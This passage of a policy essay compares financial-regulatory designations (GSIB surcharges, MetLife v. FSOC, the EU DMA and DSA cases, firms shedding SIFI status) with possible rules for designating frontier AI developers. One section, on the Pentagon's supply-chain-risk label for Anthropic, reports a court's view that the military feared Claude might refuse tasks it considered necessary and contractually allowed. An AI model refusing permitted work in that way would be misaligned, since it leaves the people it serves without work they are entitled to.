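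The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in March 2026 for the surcharges on US banks. Under the Federal Register text, banks would use averages for several indicators that they now measure on one date. The Federal Reserve (2026) also wants to reduce "cliff effects," large jumps in capital for small changes in score. The two changes work well together because averaging makes it more expensive to get below a threshold and smaller steps make it less rewarding. Bowman said on December 1 that the Fed expected to finish the rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

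### Stopping short of a line, or jumping over it

A bank cannot hide its total assets as easily as it can trim derivatives for a few weeks, particularly when regulators average the assets over a year. But it can stay below a size threshold by choosing not to grow. In a 2023 paper, Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao found that US banks bunched just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds, and used the amount of bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. The costs were substantial but well below the banks' own estimates. The method is a useful check on an industry's complaints because it relies on what banks gave up to avoid the rules.

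For years New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under the $50 billion threshold and told investors it was doing so. In 2015 it agreed to buy a rival, Astoria Financial, which would have taken it well past $50 billion in one step. That made sense because many compliance costs are fixed, and a bank with $64 billion can spread them over more business than one with $51 billion. The deal fell through, and Congress later raised the threshold.

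The bank eventually crossed the $100 billion line through two acquisitions in 2022 and 2023, the second being part of Signature Bank, which had failed two days after SVB. In January 2024 it cut its dividend, partly to build up the capital and liquidity that its new category required, and announced large losses on property loans. Its share price fell by more than a third in a day. The property losses make it hard to say how much of the fall was due to the threshold, but the case shows that a rule meant to discourage banks from becoming too large can encourage a bank near the line to merge.

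### Predictable rules and ageing numbers

The Basel Committee publishes the cut-offs, the sample totals and the banks' figures so that a bank can work out how a decision would affect its score. This makes capital planning easier and leaves little to dispute in individual cases except the accuracy of the data. Under FSOC's 2012 screen, by contrast, only the result of the first stage was predictable. A bank can also use the Basel figures to find the cheapest way to lower its score.

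Using a formula moves disagreements about who is dangerous to the design stage. US G-SIBs calculate a second score under a Federal Reserve method that is usually stricter than Basel's, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. In December, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that six US banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method.

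Part of the gap arises because the Basel method recalculates its totals every year, while the American one multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients based on data from 2012 and 2013. A US bank's score therefore rises as the economy grows, even if its share of the market stays the same. The Fed recognized the problem in 2015 and promised periodic reviews, but did not carry one out until 2026, according to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026). The forum represents the largest US banks, which would benefit from lower scores, but the criticism is sound.

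Dollar thresholds also become outdated, but more slowly than training compute thresholds for AI models. According to EconoTimes, Bowman has complained that the Fed has left some of its thresholds unchanged for four decades, and the Fed is developing a proposal to adjust them for growth every five years. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) describes a Senate bill with a similar aim.

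Updating a number also gives officials a chance to change the policy. The Fed's reform would adjust the coefficients automatically each year, which few people oppose. But it would also cut them all by one-sixth, a figure unrelated to the data behind the original method, according to *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Fed planned to raise the size thresholds for tougher standards. Some increase is reasonable after years of growth. If the original rules had included automatic indexing, regulators would have had to defend any further increase as a decision to accept more risk.

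## What courts have demanded of regulators that designate

In January 2015 MetLife asked a federal district court in Washington to cancel the designation FSOC had made the month before, and on March 30, 2016, the court ruled in MetLife's favor. MetLife could challenge FSOC's whole judgment, whereas a bank that dislikes its Basel score can dispute little besides the data.

### MetLife's challenge

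FSOC reviewed MetLife at length before designating it. *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016) recounts that FSOC told the company in July 2013 that it was under in-depth review. Staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC held a hearing in November 2014, voted 9–1 for designation in December, and gave MetLife an explanation about 300 pages long.

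MetLife first argued that section 113 did not cover it. More than 30 percent of its assets were abroad, and it claimed that foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity. FSOC called this disingenuous. In 2000, when MetLife wanted the Federal Reserve to grant it the status of a financial holding company, it had certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the argument, mainly because of the statute's wording. (An AI developer that tells investors its models are the best in the world, and a regulator that they are nothing special, can expect a similar reply.)

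The rest of the case was about whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious," the only question Dodd-Frank lets the court consider. Under this standard, a judge decides whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation, not whether the company really is dangerous. If the agency did both, she must uphold the designation even if she would not have made it herself. An agency may change its policies, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. If the designation fails, the court can only rescind it and cannot substitute a milder one.

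### Three faults

Collyer first found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance on vulnerability. In 2012 FSOC had said it would use three of its six categories, including leverage, to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case it used all six to assess what would happen once the company was in distress. FSOC's lawyers argued that the weaknesses that get a company into trouble also spread the trouble to others. They also insisted that FSOC's position had never changed, which made it hard for them to argue that FSOC had explained the change.

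One step in Collyer's reasoning is weak. FSOC drew a real distinction between assessing a company's vulnerability and estimating the probability that it would fail. An inspector can report that a house is made of wood without estimating the chance of a fire. Collyer dismissed the distinction because the guidance described highly leveraged companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable," but that phrase hardly requires calculating a probability. Still, FSOC had promised to assess how prone a company was to distress, and it assessed only the consequences of that distress.

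The court also faulted FSOC's analysis of losses. Under the 2012 guidance, a company threatened financial stability only if the disruption would be severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. FSOC added up what other companies had at stake with MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in securities backed by its funding agreements, and said the holders "could" lose money. It did not estimate how much they would lose or identify which institutions would then have to sell assets.

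FSOC also declined to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, reasoning that creditors might sell it, which would push down prices and hurt others. Collyer replied that a sale would move the danger from one channel to another, yet FSOC had counted it in both. FSOC also hadn't measured the danger in either channel, and she wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

This is the most persuasive part of the opinion. Nobody can forecast a panic precisely, but FSOC could have given a range of losses or worked through a scenario. Collyer also pointed out that FSOC's reasoning would have suited the other ground for designation, which it had not relied on. Under that ground, a company's size or interconnectedness can be enough. Evidence that fails one statutory test might therefore pass another.

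Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary," as the law required. Dodd-Frank tells FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. FSOC argued that a company's compliance costs were not a risk to the financial system. Collyer answered that billions of dollars in costs could weaken MetLife and so make its distress more likely.

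FSOC also argued that it could not know the costs, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards MetLife would have to meet. Collyer rejected this too, since FSOC had called cost irrelevant when it made the designation and had not said it would consider cost later.

The cost ruling is the weakest of the three, because "appropriate" described the decision to regulate in the power plant law, while in Dodd-Frank it describes the extra factors that FSOC may add to a list. But Collyer did not need that ruling to rescind the designation, because she held that either of the unexplained departures from the guidance was enough.

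### An appeal that never produced a ruling

FSOC appealed. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained that the court had imposed requirements Congress never enacted, according to JD Supra. FSOC argued that Congress wanted it to assume distress, and that neither the statute nor the guidance required it to put a dollar figure on the losses. It also pointed out that section 113, unlike other parts of Dodd-Frank, does not expressly require cost-benefit analysis.

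MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) lists the law professors Adrian Vermeule, Peter Strauss, Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring among those who filed friend-of-the-court briefs in the appeal. In a 2017 law review article, Schwarcz and Zaring defended section 113 as "regulation by threat." They argued that much of its value lies in discouraging other large companies from taking on dangerous business. A cost-benefit analysis of MetLife's designation alone would miss this benefit, because it comes from companies that FSOC never has to designate.

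That is a good objection to the cost ruling, but it does little to excuse FSOC's other faults. The threat of designation deters companies only if they know what to avoid, and a company has less reason to change its business to pass FSOC's published test if FSOC applies a different one.

The appeals court heard arguments in October 2016 but never ruled. The new administration ordered a review of FSOC's designations, and in January 2018 FSOC and MetLife jointly had the appeal dismissed. Collyer's opinion therefore stands, but as a district court ruling it does not bind other courts. It has had more influence on policy, since FSOC's 2019 guidance followed it on vulnerability and cost.

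### Europe's platform cases

The EU has designated large technology companies under two laws, and the companies have mostly lost their challenges. One of these laws, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), is meant to keep digital markets open to competition. According to LexBlog, a company is a "gatekeeper" under the act if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and has an entrenched position.

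The European Commission presumes that a company meets this test if it crosses certain numerical thresholds. Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label* gives the main ones as 45 million monthly users and a market value of €75 billion. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission can reject its arguments without a full investigation unless they "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

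ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, challenged its September 2023 designation before the General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024) calls the judgment the first to address the act's legal standards head on. ByteDance agreed that it crossed the thresholds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the judgment, sets out its arguments against the presumption and why they failed:

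| Part of the test | ByteDance's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact | Its value came mainly from China, and its EU revenue was low | Its value and its many EU users showed that it could afford to expand and make money from them |
| Important gateway | TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, and many of its users also used rivals | It had quickly reached half their size, and young users spent more time on it than on other networks |
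| Entrenched position | It was a challenger, and Meta and Google had copied its features | It had strengthened its position even after the copies appeared |

An AI developer could make nearly all of these arguments. Many developers are young, they lose customers to one another easily, and they can plausibly call themselves challengers to Google. But the judgment suggests that rapid growth would count against them. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which can review only points of law.

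The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses harm to the public, such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission designates a service as a "very large online platform" if it has at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A service that meets this threshold cannot avoid designation by showing that it is harmless. Once designated, it must assess the risks it creates and pay for independent audits.

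The German fashion retailer Zalando therefore disputed the count. It sells its own stock alongside goods from other merchants, and only the second business is a platform under the act. More than 83 million people visited its site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 31 million counted, based on the other merchants' share of its sales. The General Court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count every visitor because Zalando could not tell which ones had seen the other merchants' listings. The court also rejected complaints that the rule was unclear and disproportionate.

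Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that marketplaces do not create the risks that social networks do and that the duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. In November 2025 the General Court accepted that the duties interfered with that freedom but found the interference justified. It held that lawmakers could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with so many users might expose a large part of the population to illegal products. Both companies said they would appeal.

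### Why numbers have held up better

A numerical presumption shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. FSOC had to make the case that MetLife's distress could damage the economy, so any gap in its reasoning weakened the designation. The Commission started with figures that ByteDance accepted, which left ByteDance to rebut the presumption and bear the consequences of any gap in its argument. The General Court found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but they did not affect the result. Errors are more likely to invalidate a designation in a regime like FSOC's, where only the agency's reasoning supports it.

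The legislature also sets the numerical thresholds, so Amazon had to persuade judges that elected lawmakers had made a manifest error in treating large marketplaces as risky. That is much harder than showing that an agency ignored its own guidance. Numerical thresholds are quicker to defend as well. The General Court ruled on ByteDance's case in eight months, partly because it used an expedited procedure, while MetLife waited more than 14 months for a ruling.

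The right of rebuttal has let companies avoid designation for some services without going to court. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gateways even though they crossed the DMA's thresholds. After longer investigations it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, among others. The thresholds had caught too many services, and the companies had a reason to supply the evidence that showed this.

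The comparison with MetLife is limited because it rests on only a few cases from a different legal system, and European judges generally give lawmakers wide latitude on complex economic questions. Regulators that use numerical criteria can also lose on procedural grounds. In September 2025 the General Court sided with Meta and TikTok over the supervisory fees that very large platforms pay, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

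A presumption is also only as good as the link between the threshold and the harm. A site with 45 million users can reach 45 million people with an illegal product. Training compute is a less direct measure, since it indicates roughly how capable a model is but not who will use it or for what. A right of rebuttal is therefore more important for AI, and regulators also need a way to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

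### The evidence an AI designation would need

*MetLife* gives a fair idea of what a developer's lawyers would look for if Congress let an agency designate developers whose models "could pose a serious threat to public safety."

Courts reviewing an AI designation would start by comparing the decision with the agency's published guidance. If the agency had tested models differently from how it had promised, it would need to say so and explain why. Agencies would often have to do this for AI, because tests become outdated quickly. The requirement is easy to meet, since the agency only has to show good reasons for the change, not prove that the new method is better. FSOC failed to meet it because it insisted that nothing had changed.

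The lawyers would next ask how the harm would come about. A score showing that a model can find software flaws is a little like FSOC's total of exposures to MetLife. It shows that harm is possible, but the agency would still have to explain who could use the model, what they could do with it and how bad the result might be. The developer's safeguards would correspond to MetLife's collateral. The agency could discount them, for example because anyone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards, but it would have to consider them.

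Congress could make this easier, and would probably get a sounder rule, by copying Dodd-Frank's other ground and letting a model's characteristics alone justify designation. The agency would then have to show that the model had those characteristics, without predicting a particular disaster.

Whether the agency had to consider cost would depend on the statute's wording. If the statute directed it to act where "appropriate," a developer would cite *Michigan v. EPA* and argue that cost had to be considered. Congress could settle the question by specifying in the statute whether the agency must consider cost.

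### Who gets to define "frontier"

Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of its own powers. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. FSOC asked for this deference in *MetLife*. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, giving weight to the agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive. They still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a question of fact, but a court may well decide for itself, as a question of law, whether "frontier model" includes a small model with unusual abilities.

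*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," and the department decided that motors of up to 3 horsepower were small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court could choose whichever definition it thought fitted the statute better.

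The same thing could happen with AI. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained using 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach that level. If a federal law used this wording without clearly authorizing an agency to update the figure, the Institute for Law & AI expects a developer could challenge each update in court. It proposes that Congress explicitly authorize the agency to define the term and revise the definition.

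Even an explicit grant of power may be too narrow. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Officials had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster, and eventually the measure became useless. An agency that could adjust only a compute threshold might also be left with a useless measure if a new kind of model needed little compute to become dangerous.

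Congress could instead grant a very broad power, but that would raise an issue under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI gives the hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions." In the example, the department defines them by compute for ten years, then adds a capability test to catch a new kind of system. A skeptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorized the expansion.

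A related doctrine forbids Congress to give an agency lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts have rarely enforced this doctrine, and the Supreme Court kept the lenient test when it upheld a telecommunications subsidy program in 2025. The doctrine is a smaller worry for an AI law than the major questions doctrine.

The safest statute would therefore define the agency's power specifically but let it consider a broad range of evidence. It could name the agency, set a starting compute threshold, and authorize the agency to replace compute with capability tests or other measures when compute is no longer a good measure. The agency would still have to publish most changes for comment, which can take from several months to several years. Congress could shorten that process, but the rules would be somewhat worse and the public would have less chance to object.

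### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

Two courts have now ruled on the government's labeling of an AI company as a "supply chain risk," and they reached opposite results. This label differs from the designations discussed so far. A SIFI stays in business under closer supervision, while a company with this label loses customers because the government stops buying from it and can keep its products out of contractors' work.

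The dispute began when the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department then applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

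The California case concerned a 2010 procurement law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had broken this law and acted arbitrarily. It also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company due process.

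The department's evidence was thin. It explained the designation only in a four-page memo, written after the public announcements, where it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government was left with only the claim that it could not trust the company. The court found this hard to believe, because an under secretary had written to Anthropic on March 4, after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had also suggested using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential.

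The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered both necessary and allowed by its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

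Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

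Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

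The majority accepted a much looser prediction than Collyer did in *MetLife*, largely because the case involved national security and the government was choosing its own supplier. A regulator of AI developers in general could not count on the same deference. If it could, the majority's reasoning would apply broadly, because every frontier model is hard to inspect and every developer decides what its models will refuse to do.

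The case also shows how much can depend on whether a label applies during the lawsuit. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label, reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than the military's access to AI during a war. It sped up the case instead, but still took more than five months to rule.

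## How financial companies shed their designations

Of the four designated companies, only MetLife went to court. FSOC removed the other three companies' designations through its annual reviews, each time publishing its reasons and some of the figures behind them.

| | GE Capital | AIG | Prudential |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC's decision | June 2016, unanimous | September 2017, 6–3 | October 2018, unanimous |
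| Total assets | $549bn → $265bn | $549bn → $498bn | $709bn → $832bn |
| Long-term debt | $225bn → $113bn | $73bn → $31bn | $25bn → $17bn |
| Short-term funding | $98bn → $14bn | $14bn → $6bn | $12bn → $14bn |

The first number in each pair is for 2012, and the second is from the review that led to the company's release. GE Capital's short-term funding includes bank deposits, but the insurers' short-term funding excludes policies that customers could cash in early, which were FSOC's main worry about the insurers.

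### GE Capital sold most of its business

In 2012 GE Capital was the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States, and money market funds held much of it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) feared that if GE Capital defaulted, shares in some of these funds would fall below their usual price of $1 and investors would rush to withdraw from the others. By the end of 2015 no money market fund held any of GE Capital's paper, according to FSOC (2016). The company had cut its outstanding paper from $43 billion to $5 billion.

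GE Capital sold or spun off about $272 billion of assets, including Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets. It stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses, and kept mainly the units that financed aircraft, energy projects and GE's industrial customers. Cash and other highly liquid assets rose from 10 to 29 percent of its total assets, which made it less likely to have to sell loans quickly in a crisis.

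The loans GE Capital sold still existed, but they now belonged to several owners with separate funding, so a bad week in the commercial paper market could no longer threaten all of them through one company. Some of the business also went to closely supervised companies. For example, a Goldman Sachs bank took over the last of GE Capital's US deposits.

Part of GE Capital's risk only moved to its industrial parent, GE, which guaranteed or took over nearly all of its debt. GE Capital also replaced its credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single $42 billion line from GE, which had its own lines with 44 institutions. FSOC acknowledged that lenders were still indirectly exposed, and that the guarantee would be worth less if GE got into trouble at the same time as GE Capital. In January 2018, when GE was already struggling, it said it would have to put about $15 billion over seven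 years into old insurance business that GE Capital had kept. This did not endanger the financial system, so FSOC's decision still looks right, but a parent's guarantee is weaker protection than a sale.

Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said GE Capital's release from designation showed that the process was "two-way," according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. GE Capital gave four reasons for its asset sales, all commercial, such as good prices. But from early 2015 it also met regulators' staff to discuss how its plans would affect the risk it posed. Designation probably influenced the plan, but it is hard to tell how much, and GE might have sold much of the business anyway.

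### AIG and the disputed vote

AIG did most of its shrinking before FSOC designated it. Its assets fell from $1.05 trillion in 2007 to $549 billion in 2012, and then by only another 9 percent before its release. Its debt fell much further, but about half of that reduction came from selling an aircraft leasing company, whose buyer took on roughly $21 billion of debt. AIG's insurance liabilities hardly changed, going from $280 billion in 2012 to $275 billion in 2016.

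When the Financial Stability Oversight Council removed AIG's designation in 2017, it relied partly on a new analysis of how customers would behave. In 2013 it had reasoned that, if AIG's distress was severe enough, customers might cash in their policies despite the penalties and taxes. In 2017 it gave more weight to those deterrents and to past withdrawals, and concluded that AIG would probably have to sell fewer assets than the council had previously thought.

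Three members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council dissented. Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wrote in the Council's collection of members' views that the danger of a run on AIG's policies was the same as in 2013. He objected that the new analysis drew on failures of much smaller insurers in milder conditions. Gelzinis (2017) likewise argued in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* that AIG was not fundamentally different from the company the Council had designated.

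The majority had better evidence on AIG's dealings with other financial companies. Christopher Giancarlo, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, pointed out that AIG's net derivatives liabilities had fallen from $4 billion to $2 billion since 2012, and its securities lending from $8.2 billion to $2.4 billion. J. Mark McWatters, who led the credit union regulator, thought FSOC would not designate AIG if it came before the council as an unknown "Company X."

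For some members, the vote was also about designation itself. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, opposed singling out companies in a competitive industry and was glad FSOC was "getting out of that line of business." But Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, voted to release AIG even though she maintained in *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen* (2017) that regulators had "acted sensibly" when they designated it.

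The Financial Stability Oversight Council's minutes record that six members voted to release AIG and three voted against, while the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission recused himself. The statute requires two-thirds of the members "then serving." Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ruled that a recused member was not serving for that decision, so six votes out of nine were enough. Melvin Watt, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, replied that the council had ten voting members and needed seven votes. A simple majority upheld Mnuchin's ruling. No court settled the dispute, because AIG had no reason to challenge its own release.

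AIG's links to other financial companies had weakened, but the danger of a run by policyholders looked smaller mainly because FSOC had changed its estimate.

### Prudential grew and got out anyway

Prudential, the largest American life insurer, was bigger when the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) removed its designation than when FSOC imposed it. Its assets had risen by 17 percent, its insurance liabilities from $358 billion to $412 billion, and the face value of its derivatives from $230 billion to $315 billion. FSOC (2018) conceded that parts of the business had "not changed materially."

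Prudential had improved in some ways. It had more equity and less long-term debt, and its assets, excluding those held in separate accounts for customers, fell from 11.6 to 9.7 times its equity. Large banks were also less exposed to it. New Jersey's insurance department, which had gained powers to supervise the whole group, kept supervising Prudential after the Federal Reserve stopped.

But as with AIG, the argument depended heavily on how customers would behave. In its 2013 decision, FSOC had considered the full amount customers could withdraw immediately, along with a 30-day stress calculation. In its 2018 review, it considered why people buy life insurance, what they would lose by leaving, and whether Prudential or a state regulator could delay payments. FSOC admitted that frightened customers might withdraw despite the penalties, and that a freeze on payments could frighten other insurers'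 customers. It still found no "significant risk" that forced sales would disrupt markets.

Outsiders cannot check this conclusion properly, because FSOC blacked out the amount customers could withdraw in both years. FSOC also seems to have applied a softer test than section 113's "could." According to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018), Mnuchin said there was "not a significant risk" that the company could threaten financial stability, which would be true even if there were a small risk.

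Americans for Financial Reform objected in *Regulators were wrong to remove Prudential Financial from list of systemically important financial companies* (2018) that the last of the four companies had escaped the Federal Reserve's consolidated oversight. Watt voted for release this time, but in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2018) he repeated a complaint from the AIG case, that FSOC had never separately examined whether Prudential met section 113's other ground, the nature and scale of its activities. The complaint is reasonable, since either ground is enough for designation.

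FSOC may have been right to release Prudential. Its own insurance expert had opposed the designation in 2013, and a regulator should be able to correct a mistake. But FSOC presented the decision largely as a response to new developments, and it would have been more candid to say that it now disagreed with its earlier judgment.

### MetLife split itself in two

In January 2016, while its lawsuit was pending, MetLife announced it would separate much of its US retail business, with about $240 billion of assets. It said the risk of higher capital requirements had contributed to the decision. It won in court that March but still completed the separation in August 2017. The new company, Brighthouse Financial, sells annuities and life insurance. MetLife kept about a fifth of the shares at first and disposed of them the following year.

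The separation made MetLife smaller and simpler, and it would no longer directly bear losses on Brighthouse's annuities. But the policies and the bonds backing them moved to Brighthouse, which lost the support of a larger and more varied group. If a market shock hit both companies, they might still sell similar bonds at the same time. The split therefore reduced the damage one company's failure could do, but did much less to limit the damage from a shock to the whole industry. FSOC never designated Brighthouse, although its assets were several times the $50 billion at which the 2012 screen began.

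### Foreign banks changed their legal form

Deutsche Bank avoided stricter US regulation without selling anything. Its American holding company, Taunus, had $373 billion in assets and owned an investment bank and a much smaller deposit-taking bank. Owning the deposit-taking bank made Taunus a bank holding company. For about a decade, the Federal Reserve had exempted foreign-owned bank holding companies from US capital requirements if their parents were sound. Dodd-Frank ended this exemption starting in 2015.

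Deutsche Bank moved the deposit-taking bank out of Taunus, its US holding company, and left the investment bank inside, according to Institutional Investor's *Deutsche Plans U.S. Unit Overhaul*. Reuters' *Deutsche Bank changes legal status of US unit* reported that Taunus then stopped being a bank holding company on February 1, 2012. The Local's *Deutsche Bank plans restructuring to dodge US regulations* (2011) reported that Taunus would keep the same activities. Barclays had already changed the status of its own US holding company, which erased a capital shortfall that may have exceeded $12 billion.

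Fortune's *European banks try to get around Dodd-Frank* (2012) estimated that the change might spare Deutsche Bank from adding $20 billion of capital in the United States. A banking source quoted in Risk.net's *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement* denied that the bank was trying to evade the rules, and said the holding company would have had no use for the money. The bank as a whole still had to meet international capital standards.

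The defense makes sense as long as the parent is willing and able to help. But in a crisis, the parent may need the money at home, or its home regulators may block the transfer. The reorganization did not change the business that could get into trouble, but it made American creditors more dependent on decisions made in Frankfurt.

The Federal Reserve responded by adopting a rule in 2014. Foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets outside their branches had to put nearly all their US subsidiaries under an "intermediate holding company," which had to meet US capital standards. The rule applied whether or not the investment bank and the deposit-taking bank had the same immediate owner. It took effect in July 2016, more than four years after Taunus changed its status. Because the rule did not count assets in branches, it also gave banks a reason to move business into them.

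A bank can still ask for a different structure. The Fed later let Deutsche Bank put its asset management business under a second intermediate holding company, according to A&O Shearman's *US Federal Reserve Board Approves Request to Establish Second Intermediate Holding Company*. Deutsche Bank was the first foreign bank to get this permission. It needed approval to reorganize, so the Fed could consider the effects first.

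### Zions and the Hotel California provision

During the 2008 crisis, large investment banks became bank holding companies and took government money. Congress wrote Section 117 of Dodd-Frank to stop them from turning back into investment banks to escape supervision. It covers any company that had at least $50 billion in assets as a bank holding company on January 1, 2010, and took part in the government's bank bailout program. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as though FSOC had designated it. Bankers call this the "Hotel California" provision, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave.

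Zions, a regional bank in Salt Lake City with $66 billion in assets, tested it. Its chief executive, Harris Simmons, had called it "the itty-bitty SIFI" and complained of having to hire nearly 500 people for compliance, risk and audit work, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2018). American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label* reported that Zions decided to merge its holding company into its bank, mainly to lose its systemic status.

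In May 2018, before the merger, Congress raised the main asset threshold well above Zions' size. Zions could escape most of the tougher standards by keeping its holding company, but if it gave up the holding company to simplify its structure, section 117 would subject it to Federal Reserve supervision as a SIFI. Morgan Lewis' *Thanks to Dodd-Frank* (2018) describes how Zions had to appeal to avoid this odd result. The Financial Stability Oversight Council granted the appeal in September 2018, subject to conditions.

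Releasing Zions from its designation was sensible, even though little had changed except its legal form. Nearly all its business was already inside the bank, which remained under another federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A change of legal form is worth blocking when it removes a needed protection, and Zions' change removed none.

One strength of Section 117 is that the company has to supply the evidence, because supervision continues unless it persuades FSOC to end it. But A&O Shearman's *US FSOC Announces Proposed Decision to Not Apply Hotel California Provision* shows that the section's coverage is narrow. A company that grew large after 2010, or never joined the bailout program, can drop its holding company without triggering the section.

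### An anti-evasion power that FSOC has never used

Section 113(c), the anti-evasion provision that covers a company's financial activities, is broader than section 117 because it does not depend on the company's history. FSOC can use it if those activities "would" threaten US financial stability and the company is organized or operates in a way that evades Dodd-Frank's rules for systemic risk.

There is no public record of FSOC using this power, and it would have to report to Congress if it did. All four of its designations relied on the ordinary power. One reason may be that section 113(c) is harder to use, since "would" is a stricter standard than the usual "could" and FSOC must also show evasion. If FSOC can prove that a financial company is dangerous, it can usually designate the company under the ordinary power. Section 113(c) matters mainly for a company that fails the 85 percent test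 because it combines financial and nonfinancial business.

Evasion is also hard to prove if it means bad motives, and motives are a poor guide to whether a restructuring made anyone safer. GE Capital gave commercial reasons for a restructuring that greatly reduced its risk. MetLife openly said that regulation had influenced its split, but the split was real. A source close to Deutsche Bank's plan gave a respectable reason for a change that left the risky business where it was. The Federal Reserve did not have to judge Deutsche Bank's motives, because its 2014 rule applied to every large foreign bank.

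### Telling real changes from paper ones

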